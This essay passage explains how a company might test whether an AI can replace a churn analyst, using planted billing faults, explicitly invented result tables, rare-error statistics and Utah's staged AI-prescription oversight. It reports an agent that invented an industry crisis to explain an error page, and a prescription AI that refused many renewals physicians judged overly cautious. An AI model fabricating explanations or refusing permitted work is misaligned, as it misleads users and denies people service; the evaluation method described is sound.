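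The six months might not include a month in which the usual question is wrong. The company can't break its billing system to create one, but it can alter copies of old records. Suppose it prepares 20 four-month simulations for each group. The first two months are ordinary. In the third, a software update makes the billing system keep charging old cards after customers have entered new ones. Payments fail, accounts close, and the customers appear under "no reason given". The request for a report stays the same throughout.

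The fault is deliberately different from the card processor fault, which the AI might have learned about from old reports. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of AI data analysis, also plants new patterns in its tables so that a model can't rely on memory. But it sometimes asks what is wrong with a table, which would give away part of the framing here.

The AI has to notice the change, redefine the problem and tell someone who can fix it. Scoring these separately shows where it fails:

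| Invented results, out of 20 simulations | Analysts with AI | AI alone | Analysts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the rise in unexplained losses | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| Asked why payments were failing | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Told someone who could fix it | 15 | 6 | 11 |

The AI detects the rise slightly more often than the analysts do alone, but in nine simulations it mentions the rise and then ranks the reasons on the exit forms as usual. Removing the analysts loses 1 − 6/15, or 60 per cent, of the successful warnings. The interval is wide, from 18 to 80 per cent, but this loss is much larger than the 22 per cent from ordinary months.

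The company should run the simulations again and ask the AI directly whether failed payments explain the losses. If the AI can answer, it has the necessary skill and data but doesn't use them without being prompted. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) used this comparison to test AI agents that could search the web. In one example, the direct question was whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had died in March, was alive. The indirect version was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book.

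When agents used their developers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, they were typically 27.5 points less accurate on the indirect questions about people who had died. In most failures, the agents never ran a search that could have revealed the death. They did better when someone had left an official post, possibly because officeholders change routinely. If so, agents may be least likely to check things that rarely change, such as how a company charges its customers.

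With the researchers' shared search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the indirect questions about deaths from 35.5 to 94.5 per cent. Much stronger models are now available, so the company has to test the model and settings it would use.

A test that announces the change can't replace this one. In one part of *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, the agent receives a notice of what has changed and where to find the current version.

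Faults that produce no error message are particularly hard for agents. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents faulty responses from their software tools. The best agent correctly handled only 29 of 40 cases where the data was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or missing, compared with 76 of the 80 other faults.

Agents can also invent convincing explanations for faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent that found an error page where it expected news, invented an industry crisis to explain it, and sent the story to its user as a routine digest. If the analyst's replacement invented a competitor's price cut to explain the failed payments, the company might respond by lowering its own prices. The company should therefore score an invented cause lower than no explanation. It should also include simulations without a fault, since an AI that reports a billing fault every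 month would otherwise get a perfect score.

Whether the AI passes depends on how common unusual months are. If one month in ten is unusual, analysts with AI succeed in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 75%, or 88.5 per cent of months. The AI alone succeeds in 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66 per cent. Removing the analysts therefore loses 25.4 per cent of the successful months, and the AI no longer passes. If only one month in twenty is unusual, the loss is 23.8 per cent and the AI passes. This calculation counts all reports equally, although a warning about a billing fault may be worth far more than an ordinary report.

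### Errors too rare to appear in the trial

Suppose the AI made no serious errors in its 60 ordinary reports, where a serious error is one that would cost the company more than an analyst's salary. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

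p ≈ 3/n

If 60 reports contain no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. With 300 such reports, it could be near 1 per cent. The company produces 360 reports a year, so at that rate it could expect three or four serious errors annually. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 reports without a serious error.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for medical trials and recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. Gommers and colleagues needed almost 106,000 women to compare cancers that affected fewer than two in a thousand, and those cancers could take up to two years to appear. An error in a cancellation report may also go unnoticed until a price cut fails to bring any customers back.

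Analysts make serious errors too, so the company also needs to know how often they do. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, researchers planned to include 1,250 patients, which they considered feasible within two years. If none of these patients had liver problems, the same rule would put the likely rate below 2.4 in a thousand. But the researchers expected a few liver problems even without the drug, so they also included patients who had not taken it, for comparison.

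Planting faults makes rare situations more common in a test, but only the kinds somebody has thought of. The company will therefore have to keep checking after the trial.

### Handing over in stages

Utah plans this kind of checking for Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew existing prescriptions there. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the AI's renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. They then check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

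Under a separate agreement with a company called Legion, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

Doctronic's early results depend on who judges and what counts as agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, or 97 per cent if approval from either of two physicians is enough. Neither figure would meet Legion's condition. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, though the state has begun an independent review.

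The AI also declined to renew 28 per cent of prescriptions, and the physicians considered nearly a third of those refusals overly cautious. An AI can avoid many mistakes by passing cases to people, so the subscription company should count every report the AI hands back as work for an analyst.

The company could copy the three stages. Analysts would first check every report before it goes out, then every report afterwards, and finally one in ten. In the first stage, the company should save the AI's version before an analyst corrects it, because the corrected version shows only what the AI and the analyst can do together. The last stage takes little work, but at 36 checked reports a year, it would take more than eight years to check 300.

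### Choices that could reverse the verdict

The company could get a different verdict from the same AI by changing how it runs the trial. These invented results return to the 60 ordinary reports:

| Choice | Accepted from AI alone | Loss | Under 25%? | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 42 of 60 | 22% | Yes | No |
| Standing goal tells the AI to check payment logs | 50 of 60 | 7% | Yes | Yes |
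| Head of retention repairs nine rejected reports | 51 of 60 | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Only the last three months count | 18 of 30 | 33% | No | No |

The longer standing goal gives the AI part of the framing, which is fair only if the head of retention would have given an analyst the same instruction.

The head of retention worked on the nine repaired reports, and that time should count toward the human hours per accepted report. The analysts and the AI also need the same chance to revise, because managers who return an analyst's draft with comments but reject the AI's outright are testing them on different jobs.

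The last row assumes that the AI's accepted reports fell from 24 in the first three months to 18 in the next three, while the other groups' results stayed the same. A three-month trial would have put the loss at only 11 per cent. The number could fall like this if the AI began with tidy records and useful notes left by analysts, and these gradually went out of date. It could instead rise if the AI learned from its mistakes.

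*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows with a real example how repairs and the length of a trial affect the result. A Chinese lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days before people took over. The other borrowers heard only from people. By day five, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of what they owed. The gap fell to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 by day thirty, because human callers had recovered most of the money.

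The day-thirty result alone could mislead someone into thinking the AI was almost as good as people. On small debts that stayed with AI callers permanently, the gap was about 9 points after a month and about 5 after a year, though the two comparisons involved debts of different sizes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The remaining 0.8-point gap also barely shrank over the next eleven months, and borrowers who had first spoken to an AI were more likely to miss later payments. The AI callers were from around 2021, and current ones may do much better, but a short trial would still miss this kind of delayed harm.

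### Wording the verdict

The Utah office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, is a good example of careful wording. It states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office, and that it was too early for firm conclusions. This is more accurate than calling the system safe, because it tells readers who could have reported a problem.

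The subscription company could report its own result like this:

Over six months, managers accepted 42 of 60 ordinary reports from the AI alone and 54 of 60 from analysts using it. Removing the analysts therefore reduced the number of accepted reports by 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 35 per cent, so we cannot conclude that the loss is below our limit of 25 per cent. In 20 simulations of a billing fault, the AI alone redefined the problem and warned someone six times, compared with 15 times for analysts using the AI and 11 for analysts alone. We found no serious errors in the AI's 60 ordinary reports, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The head of retention set the standing goal, and nobody gave hints or repaired the AI's reports. These results apply to the model, settings and products we tested.

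The statement should also name the model and give the dates, since a new version of the model could change every number. The company shouldn't shorten the result to "AI can do 78 per cent of the analyst's job". The 78 per cent compares the number of accepted reports with and without the analysts, so the AI could reach it without ever finding a billing fault.

It would also go too far to say that AI can't do the analyst's job in ordinary months, when the loss may be as low as 6 per cent. The simulations give a stronger reason to keep an analyst. The company could summarise the result by saying that the AI can write many of the ordinary reports but hasn't shown that it can replace the person who notices when the question is wrong.
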